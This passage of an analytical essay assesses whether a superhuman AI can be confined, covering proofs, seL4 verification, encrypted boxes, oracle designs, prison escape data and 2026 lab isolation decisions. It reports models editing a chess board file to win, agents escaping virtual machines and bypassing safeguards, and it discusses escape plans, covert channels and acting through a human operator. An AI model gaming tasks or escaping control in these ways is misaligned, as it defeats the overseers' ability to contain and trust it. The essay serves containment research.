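- The search would therefore use the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10²² years, or some two trillion times the present age of the universe.

On average, an attacker would find the key halfway through the search, and cooling the computer to the temperature of deep space would reduce the energy needed by a factor of about 110, but neither makes the search feasible.

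The estimate has gaps. A reversible computer could in principle avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing bits, although it would still have to work through the keys. A large quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to find the key in about 3 × 10³⁸ steps. At a trillion steps per second, one machine would need roughly 10¹⁹ years, and a hundred machines would be only ten times faster. The most serious gap is that nobody has proved that standard ciphers have no mathematical shortcut. A superhuman mathematician might find one, though not for a properly used one-time pad.

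### Attackers go around the rules

Pessimists accept these results but doubt that they describe the situation an AI would face. Attackers seldom break a good cipher by guessing keys. In the 1940s, the Soviet Union issued duplicate pages of some one-time pads, and American codebreakers used the repetition to read parts of thousands of messages. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen signing key to forge logins and read email at about 25 organizations. In both cases the mathematics was sound, but people had mishandled the keys.

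An AI can also win at chess without playing better than its opponent if it has access to the computer that runs the game. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told several language models to beat a strong chess engine and let them run commands on the machine. The models were poor chess players, but some of them edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces to give the engine a losing position.

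This reply is strong, but the limits still matter. To read a message encrypted with a one-time pad, an AI has to get the key. If the operators generate the key outside the box and never bring it in, the AI can't take it without outside help, and the operators know which few people and machines they have to protect.

### Which restrictions resemble a chessboard?

A few restrictions on an AI are almost as well defined as the rules of chess, where both players know every legal move. A model that may give only ten yes-or-no answers, at fixed times, can send at most 1,024 different messages, however intelligent it is. An isolated machine can't do more computation than its processors allow. A program can't reveal a random secret it has never received, except by a lucky guess.

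These limits come from counting, physics or missing information, and they hold whether or not anyone is watching the AI. But each restricts only one thing. A limit on the number of answers, for example, doesn't stop a false answer from doing harm or block signals sent through the machine's heat or radio waves.

Software permissions are much less clearly defined than the rules of chess. Designers write down what a program may do, but what it can do depends on how the code and the processor behave, and nobody has a complete list of the possibilities. On some servers, the Januscape flaw in effect allowed an action that no designer had listed. Mathematical proofs can bring small programs closer to having known rules, which is why researchers are interested in verified software.

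People are even less like a chessboard, because operators who are told never to release the AI are still able to release it. An air gap falls in between, since the AI can't use a cable that isn't there, but only the staff's behavior keeps the cable out. Prisons also combine walls with staff, and they often hold inmates who are cleverer than their guards.

A designer can use this distinction without knowing how intelligent the system will be, by removing options instead of relying on rules that somebody has to enforce. For example, unplugging a network card is better than telling the software not to use it, and removing the card is better still, because nobody can then plug it back in by mistake.

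### Does extra intelligence bring smaller and smaller returns?

Some optimists go further and argue that intelligence becomes less useful beyond a certain level. *The Power of Intelligence*, an investigation into the limits of cognitive ability, notes that extra intelligence adds little when a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Extra intelligence can also add little when a task is too unpredictable for anyone to do well.

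AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives an example of the second case. Each time the ball hits one of the table's round obstacles, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the obstacles after 12 bounces. A player who measured the starting position a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces.

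Scarce data imposes a similar limit. Suppose a boxed AI wants to know how often a guard skips an evening check. After ten evenings, its estimate could easily be wrong by 16 percentage points, and it would need about 1,000 evenings to reduce the typical error to under two points. Better reasoning can't extract more information from ten yes-or-no observations, although general knowledge about guards might improve the estimate.

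Experiments also take time. If a project needs six months of thinking and six months of waiting for laboratory results, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster will still take just over six months. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues more broadly that the real world is chaotic, data are limited and many problems have no shortcut for a superintelligence to find. It adds that luck or a small asymmetry can let an ordinary person win, using chess as an example. But Caruana lost 8.5–0.5 despite having an extra knight, which suggests that the asymmetry may have to be quite large, at least when the person has little time.

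Critics reply that an intelligent agent doesn't have to predict everything. One commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that a sensible agent avoids situations where it would need to perform like a genius. An AI planning an escape could likewise choose a plan that works whatever the guard does on a particular evening. A patient system may also lose little by waiting for data, unless its operators plan to shut it down or replace it.

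*Complexity no Bar to AI* challenges the mathematical argument that AI will remain weak because many problems become enormously harder as they grow. It says this argument leaves out the extra resources an AI could acquire and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. The point about resources is weaker for a boxed AI, because its operators decide how much hardware it has. But a small advantage in intelligence can still bring large returns inside a box, because small advantages can accumulate over a long contest.

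Suppose one side wins each round with probability 55 per cent, and the contest ends when either side leads by 20 rounds. The stronger side will win about 98 per cent of the time. If it starts 10 rounds behind, it will still win 87 per cent of the time, and if it starts 18 behind, it will win about a third of the time. But if the operators end the contest after a single round, the stronger side has only a 55 per cent chance of winning.

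## Can confinement be proved to hold?

A mathematical proof can set a limit that no amount of intelligence overcomes, as the one-time pad shows. A designer would like a similar proof for a whole box, but the best-known theorem on the subject seems to rule this out. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate.

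### The impossibility proof

The argument relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will stop or run forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program and input. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, making the prediction wrong.

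Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result from halting to harm:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
3. Running *T* harms nobody, because it is an isolated calculation. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* stops, and otherwise does not.
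4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would then reveal whether *T* stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The authors then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. A controller that let such a machine act only when it would do no harm would need the procedure they have just shown cannot exist. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

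### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that judges every program correctly, but people can still prove things about particular programs. The paper's example of a hard case is the busy beaver, a program for a very simple computer that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, and according to the paper, about 40 of the programs with five internal states remained unresolved. But in 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state program with a machine-checked proof.

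The paper also sets a demanding standard for containment. A control strategy must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act in all other cases. A box that never lets anything out would prevent all harm but fail the second requirement. Operators who are willing to block some harmless actions don't need to meet this standard. For example, they could install a device that passes on only "yes" or "no", and they could prove that nothing else gets through without having to analyze the program that supplies the answers.

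The 2021 paper assumes that a perfect box exists and asks whether people could test a system inside it and then reliably decide whether to release it. The third step of the proof also assumes that an isolated calculation harms nobody. The abstract of an earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible, while the published abstract refers to "total containment". The theorem is a good reason to distrust any universal test for releasing an AI, but it gives little reason to think that a particular box will fail.

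Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics or climate change. This is a fair objection to verifying the AI itself. But a box can be much simpler than the program inside it, so its designers may be able to verify the box even if they cannot verify the AI.

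In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly that no method can give people full control of advanced AI. He accepts that people can completely verify a simple tic-tac-toe program, but holds that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. By that standard, a box with a 99.9 per cent chance of holding is not safe enough. He also quotes Yudkowsky's point that "impossible" can mean either that something has been proved impossible from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." Most of the case against boxing relies on the second meaning.

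### What researchers proved about seL4

The best-known proof about real isolation software concerns seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system kernel that leaves most jobs to ordinary programs). In 2009, seL4's developers completed a proof that its code does what its specification describes, a property called functional correctness.

Let *A* be the specification and *C* the program written in the C language. For any starting state *s* and any sequence of events *e*, the proof shows that

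states reachable by *C* from *s* after *e* ⊆ states reachable by *A* from *s* after *e*.

The proof shows that the program never does anything its specification forbids. This rules out the coding errors that let attackers take over ordinary kernels. The proof took about 25 person-years.

A program can meet its specification and still leak secrets. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random-number function whose specification allows it to return any integer. A version that always returns somebody's secret number meets that specification.

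The developers therefore needed a separate proof about the flow of information. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented one in *seL4* in 2013, covering all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. They proved a version of noninterference that allows approved one-way links between programs. They found no leaks that required changes to the code, but they identified features that operators must not let programs in different partitions share.

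The proof assumes an attacker much like a hostile AI. Every program outside the kernel may be malicious, and all of them may work together, know the code and configuration of the whole system, and try any sequence of instructions. The proof makes no assumption about the attacker's intelligence, so its guarantee for the modeled part of the kernel applies equally to a superhuman program and a human beginner.

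### What the proof assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the ways the theorem could fail to describe a real machine. The kernel includes about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof takes to be correct. The hardware must work as the model describes, and no device other than the processor may interfere with memory. The 2013 proof also assumed a correct compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, but later work removed that assumption for some processors.

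The memory assumption is a serious obstacle for AI. Large models run on graphics processors, which normally read and write memory directly, and the information-flow proof covers only computers with one processor. A developer therefore can't run a leading model on seL4 today and claim the proof applies. But the developer could put seL4 on a small computer that controls the only link between the AI's machine and the outside. The small computer's network hardware would still need verified drivers, and the proof would not cover information leaking through heat or radio waves from the AI's machine.

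The proof also leaves out timing, because the original verification had no concept of time (*Can We Prove Time Protection?*, 2019). A processor's manual describes what each instruction does but usually not how long it takes, because manufacturers want to be free to make instructions faster. Murray and colleagues thought that operators could not eliminate timing channels on ordinary hardware, only reduce how much information the channels carried.

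### Adding time to the proof

Researchers have since developed a defense called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches, so one program cannot affect how quickly another gets data from them. Before switching programs, the kernel clears the smaller caches and the processor's other hidden records of recent activity. Clearing them may take longer after some programs than others, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

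Buckley and colleagues proved that this works under stated conditions. They could not predict the exact order in which a program would use memory, so their proof covers every location it might use. If all of those locations lie within the program's own partition, and the hardware meets the stated requirements, one program's use of memory cannot affect another's timing. They had not yet proved that seL4 itself meets the first condition. In a test on a research processor, this protection reduced the measured rate of a timing channel from 9.6 thousandths of a bit per use to 0.1 thousandths, no more than the researchers would expect from sampling error.

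Trying to prove that the defense works also exposed a mistake in an earlier version. That version loaded shared kernel data into the cache in advance, which its designers believed would remove any trace of the previous program. Buckley and colleagues found that this does not reliably put the cache into a known state.

Common hardware is another difficulty. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the Intel-type and Arm processors tested in earlier work had no way to clear some of their hidden records. A research platform based on RISC-V, an open processor design, now provides the missing features. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design leaks nothing through timing beyond what its specification permits.

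The full proof is unfinished. Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026) that the original plan would have broken existing proofs in more than 685 further places, so the team had changed its approach. The team was still working on the kernel's abstract specification and would move on to the C code after that. This proof covers only programs that never communicate. One-way communication is harder because reading shared memory changes the cache, which can send a signal back to the writer. Copying the data into separate memory prevents this but adds an overhead of roughly 19 to 34 per cent for each page of memory.

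### Running an AI on encrypted numbers

In 2010, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of box in a LessWrong post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. The box uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had described the first plausible scheme for such encryption a year earlier.

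A toy version shows how this can work. Let the secret key be 101. To encrypt a bit, add a random multiple of 101, a small random even number and the bit itself:

- 1 becomes 7 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 712.
- 0 becomes 5 × 101 + 6 + 0 = 511.

The key holder decrypts a number by dividing it by 101 and looking at the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0. A computer without the key can add the two encrypted numbers to get 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11 and decrypts to 1. It can also multiply them to get 363,832, which leaves 30 and decrypts to 0. These are the correct answers to "is exactly one of the bits 1?" and "are both bits 1?", and a computer can build any calculation from these two operations.

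The remainders grow with each multiplication. Multiplying the last result by 712 should give another 0, but the remainder would be 30 × 5 = 150. This is more than 101, so dividing by 101 leaves 49, which decrypts to 1 instead of 0. Gentry's main achievement was a way to shrink the remainders during a calculation without revealing the data. Real schemes also use far larger numbers.

Christiano's box would encrypt everything the AI computes and keep the key away from the machine. The computer would perform the same operations in the same order whatever the AI was thinking, so their timing would reveal nothing. The machine would still give off heat and radio waves, but these would depend on encrypted numbers that the AI could neither see nor predict. The design therefore deals with covert channels that nobody has listed, which seL4 cannot do. But it relies on the encryption being secure, which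 nobody has proved for the schemes in use.

Encryption slows AI enormously. In 2024, Jungho Moon and colleagues reported that THOR, their system for encrypted AI, took about ten minutes to process 128 tokens (word fragments) with BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights. Without encryption, the same graphics processor could do this in milliseconds. If encryption makes a calculation 100,000 times slower, an hour's work takes about 11 years. Leading models are thousands of times larger than BERT-base, though companies are developing special chips to speed up encrypted computation.

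Encryption also protects people only until someone decrypts the answer, which might persuade its reader or contain a harmful design. Christiano suggested checking the answer while it was still encrypted and releasing it only if it passed. The box would then be only as safe as the check, and nobody knows how to write the one he had in mind, which would test whether a new AI was friendly. Operators also could not watch the AI's reasoning or use most tripwires, because the encryption would hide its activity from them too.

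### An agent with no reason to leave its room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter described an idealized agent whose computer is in a sealed room with an operator who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent tries to maximize only the current episode's rewards, so influence over the outside world comes too late to earn it anything. They proved that, with probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses, the agent eventually stops trying to gain outside power. The proof assumes that the agent has far more computing power than any real machine, that the true description of its world is among the possibilities it considers, and that the room really is sealed until the door opens. It also assumes that mistaken theories in which outside events affect the current reward need more memory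 than accurate ones, so that the design can penalize them. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a trained neural network will try to maximize only the current episode's rewards.

### Provably safe systems and their critics

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people should run powerful AI only on hardware and software that provably meet human requirements. For example, a chip could run only programs that come with a valid safety proof, and erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it. Advanced AI systems would write most of the programs and proofs. People would not have to trust those systems, because a small, simple program can check even a proof that was very hard to find.

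The labor needed to write proofs is one of the main obstacles to verified boxes. Proving functional correctness for seL4 took about one person-year for every 350 lines of code. At that rate, the 170,000 lines of Firecracker and KVM would take almost 500 person-years, not counting the rest of the Linux kernel. If AI could produce such proofs with little human labor, developers could verify much larger parts of a box. They would still have to write the right specification, and a proof checker cannot detect a requirement they left out of it.

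Critics object that proofs describe a model of the world rather than the world itself. Andrew Dickson's LessWrong essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody has models of biology or human society accurate enough to prove that an AI's actions will be safe. Even a sound proof about a device would apply only if the real device matched its description, and people would have to keep inspecting the device to confirm that it did. The seL4 developers also warn that no proof gives an absolute guarantee about the physical world. For instance, a cosmic ray can change a computer's memory and make a verified program behave incorrectly.

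The objection is very strong against proofs that an AI will never harm people, because such a proof would need a precise definition of harm and a model of how people and societies respond to the AI's actions. It is much weaker against proofs about a box. "Only these two messages may cross this link" is a short specification, and engineers can test many of the physical assumptions behind it. They can also keep the device in a locked room and inspect it, which is far easier than modeling a society.

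Proofs have an advantage over testing, because a test covers only the attacks that somebody tries. A correct proof means that *N*, the number of missed routes, is zero in the part of the box that it covers. A superhuman attacker would have to look for routes elsewhere, starting with the assumptions that the developers have published. But Tegmark and Omohundro go too far when their subtitle calls this approach "the only path to controllable AGI". A missing network card blocks a connection without any proof, and a partly verified system may still be safer than an unverified one.

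## Can an AI be useful and still confined?

Operators can close a channel completely with a proof or by leaving out a network card, but they have to leave at least one channel open to get anything from an AI. Pessimists argue that a strong enough system could do harm through any channel wide enough to be useful.

### The dilemma

Chalmers made this argument briefly in 2010 to explain why he had given up on a perfectly leakproof simulated world. A useful AI must affect people in some way, and even watching the simulation lets information out. He added that designers would have to keep information about people out of the simulation, since an AI far above human level could use that information to work out what would make its observers release it.

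Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that people could make an AI harmless by burying its computers under a dozen meters of concrete and never going near them, but such an AI couldn't help cure cancer either. They then imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to use its advice to produce technology that nobody else could invent. Alice would almost certainly have to carry out many steps she didn't understand, so the AI would in effect be acting through her.

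The argument holds even if the AI never wins Alice over. She may be impossible to bribe and determined never to connect a network cable, but her job is to follow the AI's instructions. If it sends her 400 pages of drawings for a machine that makes cheap fertilizer, she can confirm that each part matches its drawing and that fertilizer comes out, but she can't tell what else the machine does.

This is convincing when Alice has no way to check what she is building. But Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that people lose the safety of confinement as soon as they let the AI affect the world at all. That doesn't follow, because a channel may allow a lot of good and very little harm. Several designs try to create such a channel.

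### Oracles whose predictions come true

The simplest design is the oracle. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites *Thinking inside the box*, in which Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argue that isolating an oracle gives little assurance of safety if its aims conflict with its users'.

An oracle could also cause trouble without trying to escape. Suppose its designers reward it whenever a prediction comes true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that if the oracle is free to choose its words, it may well choose a prediction that makes itself come true. But people often ask about a future disaster so that they can prevent it, which would make the prediction false.

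In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs to address both problems. They assumed that the box has no leaks, that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. They also assumed that an ordinary oracle would value release above everything else, and so would always give such an answer.

### The counterfactual oracle

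Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. People ask for a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers with a number.
3. Usually, the operators shut the oracle down at once with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automatic system waits for the real share price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

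Let *F* be the true value, *o* the oracle's answer and *E* the event of an erasure. If the reward after an erasure is −(*F* − *o*)², its expected value is

−Var(*F* | *E*) − (𝔼[*F* | *E*] − *o*)².

The oracle can't affect the first term, because nobody sees its answer. It does best by making the second term zero, which means answering with the average value it expects *F* to have if nobody reads the answer. An answer that persuades people to open the box gains the oracle nothing, because people read answers only after the oracle has received its reward of zero.

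Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. An oracle rewarded for its published predictions could instead have predicted 10.5, and the company would then have made exactly that. The experiment shows the difference between the two kinds of prediction, but it doesn't test safety, because the network had no way to escape.

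The design suits warnings well. The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody hears the warning, and people can then act to prevent it. The design is much less suitable for inventions. The question "Will this medical treatment work?" produces a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs, so that the automatic system has a result to score the answer against. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, it needs a million questions to get 10,000 training examples.

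After an erasure, the operators must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects them to, it will predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the world model the system uses for planning, so people don't have to throw away real answers.

The approach still depends on the oracle caring only about its reward for the current question, and ensuring this is the same unsolved problem as with the idealized agent in the sealed room. It also depends on the automatic scoring system being secure, because the oracle would have a reason to manipulate it if it could.

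### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a list of permitted answers, which may be just "yes" and "no". People do read these answers, so the oracle can still influence the events it predicts. If it predicts which share will rise most, investors may buy that share and make the prediction true. The best questions are therefore ones whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the oracle says.

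The design can handle some questions that have no obvious test. Suppose people ask which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. They can fund the recommended project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle based on how much better its choice did. The judges can even use their own opinion of which project went better.

Safe answers can become dangerous when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust any message of up to five bits, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten. The designers might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and each oracle could supply half of a harmful answer. Designers can avoid this by checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next. This works only for problems that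 people can divide into parts whose answers can be checked separately.

### What could twenty answers do?

An AI that gives twenty yes-or-no answers can send any one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) messages. To know that this channel is safe, the operators need to know that none of those messages could do harm, which depends on how they plan to use the answers.

If the AI's answers select which of a million images an astronomer looks at first, it is hard to see how any choice could be dangerous. The risk is greater if they select which of a million molecules a laboratory makes, and one of the molecules is a severe poison that nobody has recognized. A random choice would produce the poison about once in a million attempts, but a hostile AI that recognized it could choose it every time.

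Counting the messages gives a limit on how much worse than chance the AI can be. Let *p* be the probability of harm if the operators took all *n* answers from coin tosses, and let *h* be the probability of harm from the worst possible set of answers. The coins would produce that set with probability 1/2ⁿ, so *p* is at least *h*/2ⁿ. This gives

*h* ≤ 2ⁿ × *p*.

With one yes-or-no answer, the AI can at most double the risk of harm that a coin toss would carry. With twenty, it can multiply the risk by up to about a million, so if random answers would cause harm once in a trillion times, the AI could cause it at most about once in a million. This limit holds however intelligent the AI is, but it is useful only if the operators have good reason to think that random answers are extremely unlikely to cause harm. It also covers only harm that comes through the answers.

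### Letting a proof checker speak for the AI

The AI chooses its own yes-or-no answers, so it can lie. A proof checker can remove that choice. People write a mathematical statement, and the AI writes a proof of it in a formal language. A small program checks every step and passes on only "valid" or "not valid", and nobody reads the proof. If the checker works correctly and its logical rules are sound, even a superhuman AI can't get it to accept a proof of a false statement.

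The AI can still withhold proofs. If people submit twenty true statements and the AI can prove them all, it can send any of the same 1,048,576 messages by choosing which ones to prove. But it can't use these messages to convince anyone of something false, as long as people remember that "not valid" means only that no acceptable proof arrived. Reporting all the results at a fixed time prevents the AI from also sending information by varying its speed.

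The checker needs protection because a hostile program supplies its input. A bug might let a specially written file pass as a proof or take over the checker. People can reduce this risk by using several small checkers written independently by different teams.

This arrangement is far safer than giving Alice the drawings, but mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from one bit. If they read the proof, they can trust its conclusion but also reopen a wide channel, since the AI chose every line. A developer could settle for the single bit when the statement has a practical use, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory".

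### Which valuable answers can people check?

Many useful problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, anyone with a computer can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if finding them would have taken centuries. The table compares several kinds of answer.

| Answer | What people can check without trusting the AI | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
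| Proof of a stated theorem | Every step, by machine | Whether the statement means what they intended |
| Factors of a large number | The multiplication | What someone might do with the factors |
| Delivery schedule | Its cost, and whether it meets the stated rules | Whether a better one exists, and rules nobody wrote down |
| Small program with an exact specification | A proof that it meets the specification | Requirements missing from the specification |
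| Large program | Its behavior in tests | Rare or hidden behavior |
| Drug | Its structure, and its effects in laboratory tests and trials | Rare, delayed or deliberately hidden harm |
| Political or business strategy | Some of its facts and calculations | Most of its consequences |

Testing is a weak check on a large program written by a hostile author. The program might behave properly unless it receives one particular 64-bit number, and trying every 64-bit number at a billion per second would take about 585 years. People can also ask for a proof that the program behaves properly, but they first need to specify precisely everything it should and shouldn't do.

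Drugs are easier to check than strategies, because people already test them without trusting the companies that make them. But if 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand. Researchers running ordinary trials also assume that nobody designed the drug to pass the trial. A superhuman AI might choose a molecule whose harm appears years after the trial ends.

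Strategies are the hardest to check, because people can't run a country twice to compare two policies, and the advice itself changes the situation. The most valuable things people want from a superintelligence are often strategies, which is much of why the Alice argument is strong.

Even a correct answer can do harm. The factors of a large number might let someone read other people's encrypted messages. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* raises the related case of advice that gives a defender enough information about an attacker to sabotage the attacker. Checking such advice would confirm its accuracy, but its recipients would still decide how to use it.

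### Will developers box their systems at all?

Yudkowsky and Soares think this discussion has become outdated because developers will not keep powerful systems in boxes. An assistant that can read a customer's email and use the web earns more money than one that can't. They also argue that if one company kept its AI tightly constrained, a more reckless competitor would control the future. Chalmers had already warned that competition might lead developers to ignore such constraints.

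Decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 partly contradict this prediction. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. Its models now practice on a stored copy of the web, although OpenAI's testing agents still found ways out of their virtual machines. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations and dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline.

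These decisions came after embarrassing incidents, and neither company presented them as permanent. They also apply to how models are developed, not to the products. OpenAI still sells agents that browse the web and operate apps for customers, and it built its stored web partly so that models could learn to do this.

Some products can work without a live connection. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes an option that searches only stored pages. Customers lose the latest information, and the page they want may be missing. OpenAI recommends other methods for work that needs audit-grade evidence. But the search doesn't send a request to an outside website, which removes one way an agent could pass information to strangers or tamper with their systems.

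The cost of stricter confinement is uncertain. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. This figure doesn't include isolation, which also delays research. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer, and its September pause lasted until 1 October. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI has also reserved substantial computing power for continual attacks on its own defenses.

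Training on a stored copy of the web is still much less strict than an air gap. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that disconnecting the data centers would effectively require research teams to work inside them, in places such as Iowa. An OpenAI security engineer wrote anonymously that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly change the environments.

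These obstacles are serious for a company that trains general-purpose agents. They matter less for a separate project that uses a finished model to look for proofs, because it needs few tools and little contact with other teams. Adler doubted that an air gap's security benefits would justify the burden on a company whose competitors didn't adopt one. If every developer had to use an air gap, none would fall behind its competitors by doing so, though their researchers might still have to relocate.

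## What do prisons, high-containment laboratories and nuclear custody show?

Some institutions already spend heavily and accept inconvenience to keep something in. Prisons hold people who may want to leave, high-containment laboratories hold dangerous pathogens, and nuclear custodians hold weapons and the material for making them. All three rely on defence in depth. Their long histories also show how well people maintain barriers through years of routine work, which we cannot learn from a hacking contest or a mathematical proof.

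### Who gets out of prison

A prison's outer wall is the last of several barriers. Inside it are locked cells, internal gates, searches, cameras and counts. Staff in US federal prisons carry out five official counts a day, according to the Bureau of Prisons (2024). Managers also sort prisoners by risk. Those who seem most likely to escape or do harm face the most barriers, while others live in open prisons or camps that may not have a fence.

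The table gives figures for England and Wales in the year to March 2026, from HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service.

| How prisoners got out | Number |
|---|---|
| Broke out of a closed prison | 0 |
| Got away from an escort | 14 |
| Walked out of an open prison | 78 |
| Failed to return from temporary release | 51, out of 404,005 releases |
| Staff released them by mistake | 192 |

HMPPS counts only the first two rows as escapes. The prisons held 87,342 people at the end of March, according to the *Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales* (2026), so there was about one escape for every 6,200 prisoners. No year since 2005 has had more than four breakouts from closed prisons. Category A, the strictest level, is for prisoners whose escape would be highly dangerous, and only two of them have escaped in 29 years. One was John Anslow, who escaped in January 2012 when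 masked men attacked the van taking him to court.

This is good evidence that restricting a person's options can work even when that person has years to plan. In open prisons, by contrast, a way out exists and every prisoner knows it, so *r* and *q*, the terms used for the sandbox incidents, are close to 1. But *u*, the chance that a prisoner will use the way out, is low because many are close to release and would lose a great deal by running. An AI that wanted to leave would be more like a Category A prisoner, and it might not fear a longer sentence.

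Staff mistakenly released nearly 14 times as many prisoners as escaped. Typical causes include misplaced warrants and miscalculated sentences. The staff believed they were following a valid order, so nobody had to persuade or bribe them. An independent review found that officials had limited understanding of how much risk these errors created.

In the United States, most escapes are from places with few barriers. Prison Legal News describes a survey for 1991 in which prison systems reported 5,793 escapes, equal to 0.78 per cent of prisoners. Only 399 of the escapes, about 7 per cent, were from medium- or maximum-security prisons. In one state's records, cited by CBS News, all but three of 381 escapes were from unsecured facilities. In 2021, NTD carried a news agency's report that 29 prisoners had escaped from federal custody in 18 months, all from minimum-security camps. Jack Donson, a former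 federal prison case manager, said in the report that anybody could escape from any camp at any time.

Moving prisoners is riskier than holding them. In England and Wales, only one prisoner escaped for every 54,000 journeys escorted by contractors, but those journeys accounted for 11 of the year's 14 escapes. CBS News reports that Gonzalo Lopez, a convicted murderer, escaped from a Texas prison bus in 2022 and killed a family of five. An internal review blamed many security lapses, including a shortage of staff.

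### The Clinton escape, and crime run from a cell

In June 2015, Richard Matt and David Sweat escaped from the maximum-security Clinton Correctional Facility in New York State. Joyce Mitchell, who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop, had formed a close relationship with them and smuggled in tools, some hidden in frozen meat. A guard who had accepted paintings from Matt carried the meat to him without passing it through a metal detector, and said he knew nothing about the tools. The two men were free for three weeks before police killed Matt and captured Sweat.

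New York's inspector general reported in 2016 that other barriers had long been failing. Gate staff rarely searched employees' bags properly, and cell inspections were careless. Officers recorded Sweat as present on many nights over several months when he had left his cell to prepare the escape route, because they did not carry out the night counts as the rules required. Barriers that depend on people can stop working in this way without any visible change to a prison's walls, locks or schedule of counts.

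Electronic monitoring can have similar weaknesses. The Bureau of Prisons requested $35.5 million for about 6,300 more cameras, partly because prisoners knew where the blind spots were and used them for assaults and smuggling. Poor video had also made it harder to prosecute staff and prisoners for bringing in contraband. The Justice Department's inspector general issued a warning after staff at a camp in Beaumont, Texas, failed to notice that four inmates had escaped, according to HSToday.

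Prisoners can do serious harm without escaping. In May 2006, leaders of the First Capital Command, a gang that began in a São Paulo prison, used mobile phones to direct riots in dozens of prisons and attacks on police across the state. The attackers killed dozens of police officers and prison guards. The prison's physical containment held, but its informational containment, in Bostrom's sense, had failed. In England and Wales, prison staff found mobile phones 11,916 times in a year when nobody broke out of a closed prison.

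### How pathogens leave laboratories

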